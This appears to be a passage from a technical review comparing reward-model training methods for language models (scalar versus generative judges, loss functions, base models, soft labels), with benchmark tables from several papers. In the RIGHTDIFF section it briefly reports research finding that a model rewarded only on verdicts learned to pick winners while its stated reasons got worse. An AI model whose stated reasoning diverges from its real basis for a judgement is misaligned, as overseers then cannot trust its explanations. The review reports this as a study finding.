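| 32B | −2.4 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 72B | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The quality labels raise both PPE scores and lower the RewardBench score at every size, while the average hardly changes. They may also be useful in ways these benchmarks don't measure. For example, a developer may want to discard every response below a fixed standard, which a model trained only on comparisons can't do reliably.

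More attributes add so little partly because they largely measure the same thing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, compares the scores a language model gave responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. All four scores tend to be high when a prompt is easy or the model answering it is strong, so the developers subtracted the average effect of each prompt and each answering model. Even then, helpfulness correlated at 0.71 with honesty, 0.75 with instruction following and 0.64 with truthfulness.

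The developers kept only helpfulness, which was the best single attribute on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Truthfulness was slightly better on RM-Bench and on the average of the three benchmarks, but they rejected it because it was the least representative of the other attributes. This evidence concerns a judge used to label data, not a reward model trained on the labels. Still, it suggests truthfulness as the second rating to add, because it overlaps least with helpfulness and so should contribute the most new information.

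## Does training a reward model to write out its judgement change the comparison?

Training a reward model to write out its judgement has changed benchmark scores by 1.5 to more than 15 points, sometimes lowering them. The effect depends heavily on whether the base model could already reason at length, and also on the text the model learns from. When a stronger language model wrote that text, much of the gain comes from the data rather than the objective.

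### How a generative reward model learns to judge

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt, the responses and a finished judgement, and trains it to predict the judgement one token at a time:

loss = −Σ log P(token | prompt, responses, earlier tokens of the judgement)

If the written judgement is just "1" or "2", the training loss is close to the Bradley-Terry loss. When nearly all the probability falls on those two tokens, the probability of the right one is σ(z), where z is the model's raw output for the right token minus its raw output for the wrong one. The loss is then −log σ(z), with z in place of the score gap. But the model reads both responses together, so z need not equal one response's score minus the other's. If a 150-token explanation comes before the verdict, the verdict supplies only one of about 150 terms in the loss, so training mostly rewards imitation of the explanation.

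Reinforcement learning can do without a written example. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, and a program compares each verdict with the label. The studies below that use reinforcement learning all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each judgement an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight judgements reach the right verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the text of the right ones more likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

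This suggests a rough test for distinguishing the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. If a developer could run the training with only the original labels, the objective has changed. If somebody has to write reasoning first, that reasoning is additional data, even though it enters through a different loss.

### Human explanations did not help

As part of the matched design of HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators justified each preference in writing. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to compare two responses, write a justification and then state which was better. They used the same base model and tasks for their scalar models, which output only a number.

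| What the model produces | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement, with no training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Full justification | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Closing statement only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| A score, regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |

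The last two rows come closest to changing only the objective, since both models learn only which response was preferred. The scalar model leads by 1.5 points, entirely because of its Reasoning score. Averaged over the other three categories, the label-only model is slightly ahead, 89.7 to 89.4. The better scalar objectives, which also use ratings or preference strength, reached 92.7 and 93.0.

Adding the justification lowers the score by another 1.9 points. The justifications are human-written, so this drop is an effect of the data. The Chat Hard score rises by 2.2 points, but the Reasoning score falls by 6.0. The justifications average 483 characters, which is enough to explain why an answer is better but seldom enough to check a calculation, so a model that imitates them may judge answers to a maths problem without working it out.

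Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses is harder than scoring one, and that the model learns the reasons for a preference better implicitly than from people's explanations. They also warn that 6,600 free-form examples from general conversation may not be representative. Training on up to three justifications per task instead of one did raise the score from 86.1 to 88.1, mostly through gains on Chat Hard.

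### The same 40,000 samples, scored and reasoned about

Much of the same NVIDIA team returned to the question with more data and reinforcement learning in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They collected human preferences on 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English. They trained scalar models with scaled Bradley-Terry and generative ones with GRPO. The table gives results on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

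| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative models score higher in seven of the eight comparisons, by about three points on average. With the full dataset, the RM-Bench gain comes entirely from maths (82.7 to 91.4) and code (66.1 to 75.0). Chat barely changes, and Safety falls by 0.8. This is the opposite of the HelpSteer2 result, where writing out the judgement lowered the Reasoning score most.

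But the two columns share only the samples. The generative models' reward depends on how well they predict each response's helpfulness rating as well as the preference between the two responses, while the scalar models were trained without the ratings. Suppose people rated the responses 4 and 2 and called the first "better". A generative model that predicts ratings of 5 and 2 and a preference of "much better" loses one point for the rating and one for the preference, so its reward is −2.

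The larger problem is that the scalar and generative models started from different base models. The scalar models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the generative ones from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model derived from it and trained further on reasoning tasks. Wang and colleagues had first tried the 70B model for the generative ones, without success.

| Base model, trained on all samples | Scalar: RM-Bench / JudgeBench | Generative: RM-Bench / JudgeBench |
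|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78.5 / 68.9 | 72.5 / 53.4 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Not reported | 82.7 / 75.1 |

With the base model held fixed, writing out the judgement lowered scores by 6.0 points on RM-Bench and 15.5 on JudgeBench, where guessing scores about 50. Starting from the reasoning model raised them by 10.2 and 21.7 points. No teacher wrote judgements for this training, so the preference data did not grow, but the reasoning ability still came from data used earlier to train the base model. The comparison lacks a Bradley-Terry model trained from the 49B model, which would show how much of the generative model's lead could come from that starting point alone.

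Choosing the training data well improved the RM-Bench score nearly as much as changing the objective. A scalar model trained on only the multilingual fifth of the dataset scored 3.9 points higher than a scalar model trained on all of it. A generative model, which writes out its judgement, scored 4.2 points higher than the same baseline when trained on the full dataset. Training took 6 node-hours for the multilingual scalar model and 3,264 for the generative model.

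### Imitating verdicts, or earning them

*HelpSteer3-Preference* does not include a version trained by imitation on the same samples. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison, though on a different task. Its model, built on Qwen3 8B, reads a principle such as "favour concise answers", a prompt and a list of responses, then reasons and outputs scores and a ranking. Four strong language models labelled about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. GRPO then rewarded agreement with those labels and penalised larger errors more heavily. For example, swapping responses whose true scores are 5 and 2 is penalised more than swapping a 2 and a 1.

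The researchers tested each change on RABench, their own benchmark of 1,002 ranked lists.

| Version | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9 |
| No reward for correct format | 78.5 |
| Reward only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No written reasoning at test time | 73.9 |
| Pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B without training | 71.3 |
| No principles | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3 |

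Replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the same data lowers the model's score by 19.6 points, leaving it 9 points below where it was before any training. By the test above, this is an effect of the training objective, and the largest so far. Yu and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model overfits by memorising, while reinforcement learning generalises.

A simpler reason may be that the training examples contain scores and rankings but, as the paper describes them, no reasoning. A model fine-tuned on them would learn to answer at once, and Qwen3 8B does better when it reasons first. This can't fully explain the result, because the fully trained model still scores 73.9 with its reasoning switched off. RABench also probably overstates the gain from reinforcement learning, since its labels came from the same four language models and the same procedure as the training labels,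 followed by a human check. No Bradley-Terry model was trained on these lists, so the experiment compares two ways of training a generative model but provides no evidence about scalar ones.

### When a stronger model writes the reasoning

Fine-tuning works much better when the examples include the reasoning. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models without reinforcement learning. They drew 20,000 varied examples from a pool of more than 4 million and had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, judge each one against a written rubric. They kept the roughly 14,000 examples where its verdict matched the existing label. Each training example has a long reasoning trace, a verdict and a short explanation.

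Their ablation uses Qwen3 14B and LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full R3 data | 83.5 | 90.2 |
| No short explanation | 83.1 | 90.2 |
| Pairs only | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Yes-or-no judgements only | 81.6 | 88.8 |
| Ratings of single responses only | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Examples drawn at random | 77.0 | 86.6 |
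| No rubric | 76.3 | 87.9 |
| No reasoning trace | 71.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3 14B without training | 81.5 | 88.7 |

Every trained row uses the same loss, so these differences all come from the data. Removing the reasoning traces lowers the RM-Bench score by 12.3 points, far more than restricting the data to pairs does, which suggests that training on long reasoning helps. The short after-the-fact explanations, which most resemble the human justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, add only 0.4 points.

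The complete method improves on the untrained model by only 2.0 points on RM-Bench and 1.5 on RewardBench, whereas training on verdicts without reasoning makes it 10.3 and 6.1 points worse. Much of the traces' benefit therefore comes from preventing fine-tuning from damaging an ability that Qwen3 14B already had. (Smaller models gain more. Qwen3 8B rises from 72.4 to 81.4 on RM-Bench with full fine-tuning.) The same damage would explain part of the collapse in *RewardAnything*. This explanation also fits the HelpSteer2 result, where training on bare labels raised the score by 6 points, because Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was not a reasoning model and had no habit of reasoning to lose.

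### Rewarding the right reasons

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of training, fine-tuning and GRPO. Its model lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or not, and turns the material ones into a rubric. It then judges both responses on each criterion and picks a winner. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the example judgements for about 109,000 existing pairs, including Skywork and HelpSteer3 data. The researchers again discarded judgements that contradicted the label. They used 50,000 of the rest for fine-tuning, then ran GRPO on 5,000 other pairs that the fine-tuned model had judged correctly two to six times out of eight.

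Rewarding the verdict alone would give full credit to a lucky guess, so the verdict reward is multiplied by a score for how well the written judgement matches the teacher's. Another language model matches the differences and criteria in the two judgements. If the teacher listed four points and the reward model's claims match three of them with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the match score is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. A correct verdict then gets a reward of 0.6, and a wrong one gets 0.

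| Training of Qwen3 8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's judgements | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on verdict plus evidence | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning on verdict times evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict requires no data beyond the original labels, so it counts as a change of objective. It gains 1.2 points on one benchmark and loses 1.7 on the other. The full reward gains 1.9 and 2.6 points, but computing it requires the teacher's list of reasons for every pair, so it still uses the teacher's data, through the reward instead of the examples. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, accuracy rose from 74.5 after fine-tuning to 75.1 with the verdict reward and 77.7 with the full reward.

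The third and fourth rows use the same evidence, so how the two rewards combine is a question of the training objective. Multiplying them instead of adding them adds 1.0 and 2.1 points, which is about as much as new pairwise losses add.

Chen and colleagues also report that correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6% under the verdict reward and fell to 5.1% under the full reward. The fall is less impressive than it looks, since the full reward directly trains the model to match such evidence. The rise is more informative because it shows that a model can learn to pick winners while its stated reasons get worse.

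### Where scalar and generative models stand in late 2026

None of these ablations includes a scalar model trained on the same data, so an overall comparison of scalar and generative models has to use finished models. In mid-2025, scalar models were ahead. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 with plain Bradley-Terry on their 26 million curated pairs, and report that the 8B Llama version beat all existing open reward models on all seven of their benchmarks. The 8B Qwen version beat J1-Llama-70B, a generative model almost nine times its size, on four of the five benchmarks with scores for both, including JudgeBench (73.4 to 60.0), and trailed it by 0.1 on RM-Bench. RM-R1, a 32B generative model, beat both on RM-Bench with 83.9.

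*RIGHTDIFF* claims to surpass all open-source reward models, with an average of 81.1 across RewardBench and RM-Bench. The claim holds only among the models in its table, which leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2 and includes scalar models only from 2024. Several developers have built reward models on Qwen3 8B, so these can be compared with the base model held fixed.

| Model built on Qwen3 8B | Kind | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
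|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 26 million pairs | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| R3 | Generative | 14,000 judgements | 88.8 | 81.4 |
| RewardAnything | Generative | 4,000 lists | – | 86.4 |
| RightDiff | Generative | 50,000 judgements, then 5,000 pairs | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM, as tested by Chen and colleagues | Generative | – | 82.2 | 74.4 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 88.2, seven points above RightDiff, and even its 1.7B version averages 84.5. The proprietary judges that RightDiff beats are also old. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 91.8 and 86.2 when Anugraha and colleagues tested it without special training.

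RewardAnything appears to lead on RM-Bench with 86.4, the mean over three difficulty levels. For most models in these papers, that mean matches the mean of the four subject scores, but RewardAnything's subject scores average 83.1. It was also instructed to put accuracy before length and style, which is what RM-Bench tests. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. One older Skywork model gets 64.7 on RM-Bench from Liu and colleagues and 72.6 from Yu and colleagues. So scalar models' lead on RewardBench looks real, while on RM-Bench the best models of each kind are about level.

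R3 comes within 1.2 points of Skywork-Reward-V2 on RM-Bench with less than a thousandth as many training examples. Both were trained on judgements from stronger language models, but Skywork-Reward-V2's examples contain only the verdicts, whereas each R3 example includes a page or more of reasoning. R3 also started with an advantage because a language model can already judge responses when prompted, while a scalar model's scoring layer has to be trained from scratch.

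Generative reward models have a small published advantage when used to train other models. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5 7B. The average score across Arena Hard and two versions of AlpacaEval was 48.7 with the generative RightDiff 8B, and 47.1 with both RightDiff 4B and a first-generation Skywork scalar model.

### What each judgement costs

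A scalar model uses about as much computation to score a response as a language model uses to generate one token. A generative model writes hundreds of tokens, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation. They consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, which may need millions of scores, but acceptable for small evaluations.

Comparing responses in pairs further increases the compute needed. To find the best of 16 responses, a scalar model computes 16 scores. A pairwise judge needs at least 15 written comparisons in a knockout, or 120 to compare every pair. These numbers double if it reads each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response. RewardAnything avoids most of this extra compute by ranking a whole list in one judgement.

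Extra computation also improves accuracy. Averaging 32 judgements raised the generative HelpSteer3 model from 82.7 to 84.0 on RM-Bench and from 75.1 to 78.6 on JudgeBench, but took more than 3,200 times as much computation as a scalar score. The study didn't test a scalar approach that used a similar amount of computation, such as a much larger model or an average of many models.

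## Does the better loss depend on the base model or on the labels?

It depends on both, but the evidence showing the largest effect is the least reliable. On base models with up to 10 billion parameters, regression beats Bradley-Terry by about 13 points on average, whereas at 70 billion the two nearly tie. Much of the 13-point gap probably comes from Bradley-Terry runs that went wrong. In a better-controlled experiment on very small models, which varied both the loss and the labels, the loss's effect on the scores depended on the labels, but its effect on accuracy hardly did.

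### Forty base models, two objectives

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built two reward models from each of 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained one by regression on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and the other on HelpSteer2-Preference with the regular Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives RewardBench scores for some of the strongest base models and for the only three where Bradley-Terry scored higher.

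| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Regression's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3-small 7B | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
| Falcon3 1B | 53.9 | 54.8 | −0.9 |
| Mean of all 40 | 75.6 | 62.6 | about 13 |

Two of the three exceptions are the base models on which regression did worst. In Wang and colleagues' matched comparison at 70 billion parameters, the same two objectives were only 0.9 points apart.

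### Why the gap is so much wider than at 70B

The full results from Ahrabian and colleagues don't support their suggestion that regression's lead narrows as base models get stronger and may close by 70B. Regression leads by an average of 5 points on the 12 models below 3 billion parameters, 17 points on the 7 models between 3 and 6 billion, and 16 points on the 21 larger ones. They cite Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but the lead on Gemma is larger than the overall average, and the largest lead is on Falcon3 10B, the third-best model under regression. The lead is small on the smallest models mainly because both objectives do badly on them.

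Bradley-Terry can also work with a small base model. Malik and colleagues used it to train one of the 40 base models, an 8B Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned for its Tulu 3 project. The reward model scored 78.8 on RewardBench when trained on the institute's own 270,000 preference pairs, and 85.9 when the Skywork pairs were added. Ahrabian and colleagues got 62.1 from the same base model with Bradley-Terry and 84.2 with regression. So the problem is specific to training small models on the small dataset they used, or to how they trained them.

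One difference is the amount of training. The regression models made two passes through the data and the Bradley-Terry models made one. At a batch size of 64, one pass through 6,766 pairs takes about 106 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. Two passes through about 20,000 rated responses take over 600 updates. The learning-rate search also went up to 9 × 10⁻⁶ for regression but only 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Bradley-Terry. An AdamW update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so regression could move the weights about ten times as far in total. This could matter a lot for a scoring layer trained from scratch. A single pass was enough at 70B, where a longer run overfitted, but small models may need more updates. Nobody has tested this by giving small Bradley-Terry models a second pass through the same pairs.

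The regression models also benefited somewhat from preference labels. Each model outputs five ratings, and Ahrabian and colleagues combined them using the weights that best ordered the validation pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. One weight, presumably the one for verbosity, could only be zero or negative, so the search could correct a bias towards long answers. But five weights fitted to 352 pairs can add only limited information, and the same pairs were also used to choose the best checkpoints for the Bradley-Terry models. At 70B, a regression model trained on helpfulness alone, which needs no such weights, did better than the five-attribute version.

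The missing ties are a third possible explanation. HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out about a third of the pairs, and only regression could learn from them. This probably explains little of the gap, because the 70B Bradley-Terry models were trained without the same pairs, and putting the most disputed ones back made a model worse. Shen and colleagues also found that even doubling a dataset raised accuracy on held-out pairs by less than 5% on average.

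The best explanation is unstable training, which Ahrabian and colleagues report for Bradley-Terry along with more overfitting. The Chat scores support this. Chat is the easiest category, and every regression model scored at least 84.6 on it. With Bradley-Terry, Falcon3 7B scored 50.6 and Falcon3 10B scored 53.1, where guessing would score 50. A slightly less efficient loss would not leave a 10-billion-parameter model near chance on easy questions, and a 70B model trained with the same loss scored 97.5 on Chat. Overall, 14 of the 40 Bradley-Terry models scored below 60, compared with 2 of the regression models.

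Someone with a small base model and fewer than 7,000 pairs still has good reason to try regression first, because it worked with ordinary settings on almost every model. But the 13-point gap is specific to these two recipes and this dataset, and a better-tuned Bradley-Terry recipe could shrink it considerably. The gap also ranged from −2.6 to 28.2 points across base models, and without repeated runs it's unclear how much of that variation would recur.

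### How much the base model matters

Ahrabian and colleagues designed their study to measure the effect of the base model. Half of the top 30 models on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used Llama 3, so the researchers treated Llama as the default and looked for better base models of similar size. They report gains of 3% to 14%, which match the point differences below.

| Size | Default | Best with regression | Best with Bradley-Terry |
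|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, +10.8 | Gemma 2 2B, +14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B, +3.1 | Qwen2.5 3B, +13.6 |
| 6B and over | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B, +4.9 | Qwen2.5 7B, +7.4 |

The 14-point gain overstates the benefit of a better base model, because Gemma 2 2B also has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model in its group. The second-largest gain is relative to a Llama model that scored only 56.9 with Bradley-Terry, which may have been another failed run. The regression results for the two larger groups are more trustworthy, and they show a benefit of 3 to 5 points, which is more than most new losses have gained in controlled comparisons.

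The best base model can also change with the objective. Phi-3-small ranks second of 40 with Bradley-Terry but thirtieth with regression, while Falcon3 10B ranks third with regression but near the bottom with Bradley-Terry. If these differences are real, a developer needs to choose the base model and the loss together.

The base model's fine-tuning matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues compared several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B using regression, and Malik and colleagues did the same with Bradley-Terry on a mixture of Tulu and Skywork pairs. The Tulu models come from successive stages of one training process: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

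| Starting model | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench 2, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both studies found that a fine-tuned chat model is a much better starting point than a raw one. The later stages lowered the score by 4 points in the first study but made almost no difference in the second. In the first study, the Reasoning score fell furthest, which surprised Ahrabian and colleagues because the last stage is supposed to improve maths. The studies differ in loss, data and benchmark, any of which could explain the different results.

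### Base models and datasets under one loss

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the base model, the data and the training settings. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores for the best run in each combination.

| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
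| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Some effects of the data are the same for every base model. Combining the datasets always helps. The Tulu pairs give factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher on all five models, and the Skywork pairs give higher scores on focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic.

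How much combining the datasets helps depends on the base model. With the Tulu pairs alone, Llama leads Qwen by 5.7 points, but with both datasets Qwen leads by 0.5. Most of Qwen's gain comes from the Ties category, where it scores 56.0 with the Skywork pairs alone and 87.6 with both datasets. Ties has only 102 prompts but counts for a sixth of the total score. Malik and colleagues also used this benchmark to pick the best runs, so small differences between the scores are unreliable.

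In maths, the base model matters more than the data. The Qwen reward model trained on the Skywork pairs scores 71.6, slightly more than the 69.9 scored by a Llama model with ten times as many parameters. Qwen's chat models are strong at maths, and the reward models seem to inherit that strength.

The best base model also depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Tulu and another from Llama Instruct, with the same pairs, learning rate and number of epochs. They then used both with a Tulu language model.

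| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. The Llama-based reward model was better at choosing among 16 finished answers but almost useless for reinforcement learning, which started from a score of 54.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. They also found that a reward model trained on either of the two datasets tends to rank its own base model's outputs higher than other reward models do.

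### Training for more than one epoch

Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues tested one, two and three epochs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
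| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch adds about 3 points for Tulu on its own pairs at the two lower learning rates but lowers the score by nearly 3 at the highest. The gains of 1.1 and 0.3 in the last two rows could be noise, since two runs with identical listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. A third epoch never improves on the second.

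These results make it harder to compare two losses when one was trained for more epochs than the other. The difference in epochs alone could shift the result by 3 points in either direction, more than the gap between most losses. That difference would not explain a 13-point gap on datasets this large, but its effect may be bigger with only 6,766 pairs.

### Five objectives, four kinds of label

In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base, one for each combination of five objectives, four sets of labels and three random seeds. They trained each one for a single pass through the same 99,926 pairs. DeBERTa-v3-base is much smaller than the other language models in this section.

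The objectives were Bradley-Terry, NormBT, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, APLOT and DARM. DARM adds a second loss that trains the model to score a response higher with its real prompt than with the same prompt with words masked.

The labels differed in how confident they told the model to be. An ordinary label, or hard target, says that the chosen response is certainly better. A soft target, like the soft labels made from preference strength, gives a probability t instead, and the Bradley-Terry loss for a score gap d becomes:

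loss = −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(d))

With a soft target t, the loss is lowest when the reward gap d equals log(t / (1 − t)), and training shrinks wider gaps. The targets in this study ranged from 0.905 to 0.995, so the ideal gaps ranged from 2.3 to 5.3. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to DeBERTa's representations of the responses and used its confidence in each pair as the target, rather than using targets from people.

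Suppose three pairs have targets of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91. The table shows what each version of the labels would do with them.

| Labels | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Average ideal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| Own target | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.3 |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3.3 |

The shuffled version is the important control because it keeps the same pairs and target values but gives each value to a different pair from the same source. If a benefit remains after shuffling, it comes from softening the labels in general, and if it disappears, it depends on which pairs have the strong labels.

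Soft targets made little difference to accuracy. On 22,561 test pairs with new prompts, each of the 15 combinations of an objective with soft targets scored within a quarter of a percentage point of the same objective with hard targets, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference of more than one point. The choice of objective also made little difference. With hard targets, Bradley-Terry, NormBT and batch sum-to-zero all averaged 74.6%, while APLOT and DARM were about a point lower. The NormBT and APLOT papers had both reported gains. The test pairs in this experiment came from the same sources as the training pairs, so it could have missed gains on unfamiliar data.

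The labels did change the size of the score gaps. The table shows the average gap, regardless of which response scored higher, as a percentage of the average gap with hard targets.

| Objective | Own target | Uniform | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.6 | 82.9 | 81.8 |
| NormBT | 92.1 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| Batch sum-to-zero | 92.6 | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| APLOT | 89.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| DARM | 91.1 | 77.8 | 83.2 |

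The gaps are 6 to 9 percentage points smaller in the shuffled column than in the first under every objective, and they shrink in all 15 pairings of objective and seed. If only the target values mattered, the two columns would match. Three further shuffles gave similar results with Bradley-Terry.

This probably happens because the classifier tends to be more confident on pairs that are also easy for the reward model. When each pair keeps its own target, the easy pairs have high targets and their gaps can stay wide. Shuffling gives some of the easy pairs low targets, which narrows their gaps. The results fit this explanation. When trained with Bradley-Terry, the reward model correctly orders 90% of the pairs in the half where the classifier is more confident, compared with 57% in the other half. The more confident half also accounts for most of the difference in gap size.

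Wider score gaps do not necessarily improve predictions. After Lin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to make its predicted probabilities as accurate as possible, the models with matched and shuffled targets predicted preferences about equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, gained 3 points by using agreement among annotators as a signal of preference strength. That signal added new human judgements, whereas Lin and colleagues' classifier could only use information already in the pairs.

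### When the objective reverses the effect of the labels

The clearest interaction appeared when Lin and colleagues edited responses and measured how much the scores changed. One set of edits lengthened or shortened a response, or added a positive, negative, agreeing or disagreeing remark. Another set changed only the formatting, for example by adding a heading.

With Bradley-Terry, uniform targets made the scores less sensitive to the first set of edits than matched targets did, by 3.0% of the average score gap under hard targets. With APLOT, the difference was in the same direction but larger, at 6.7%. With NormBT, matched targets gave the lower sensitivity, by 3.3%. The direction of each of these differences was the same in all three seeds. With batch sum-to-zero and DARM, the direction varied between seeds, so the labels may have made no difference.

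Scale could explain part of this, since halving every score would halve the effect of edits on a model's scores without changing any ranking. For Bradley-Terry and APLOT, Lin and colleagues therefore shrank the hard-target model's scores until its average gap matched that of each soft-target model. After this, only APLOT with uniform targets was still clearly less sensitive to both sets of edits. The Bradley-Terry results matched what shrinking the scores would produce.

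However, scale can't explain the reversal under NormBT. With uniform targets, NormBT had smaller score gaps than with matched targets, yet its scores changed more in response to edits. So the objective changed what the model learned from the labels. A developer who wanted a reward model that ignores superficial changes would choose different labels for NormBT than for APLOT, and an accuracy benchmark would not show this.

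Whether lower sensitivity is good depends on the edit. Cutting a response to about half its length often makes it worse, and a good reward model should then score it lower. Lin and colleagues did not collect quality labels for the edited responses or use the reward models to train a language model.

### Why the fitted reward depends on which responses were sampled

Theory also suggests that the data and the loss interact. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score per response can explain every preference. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when this assumption fails, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the training data, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

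Their example of preferences that break the assumption has three people rating three responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second person | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Third person | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the three people has a consistent ranking, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so training can only fit their preferences approximately.

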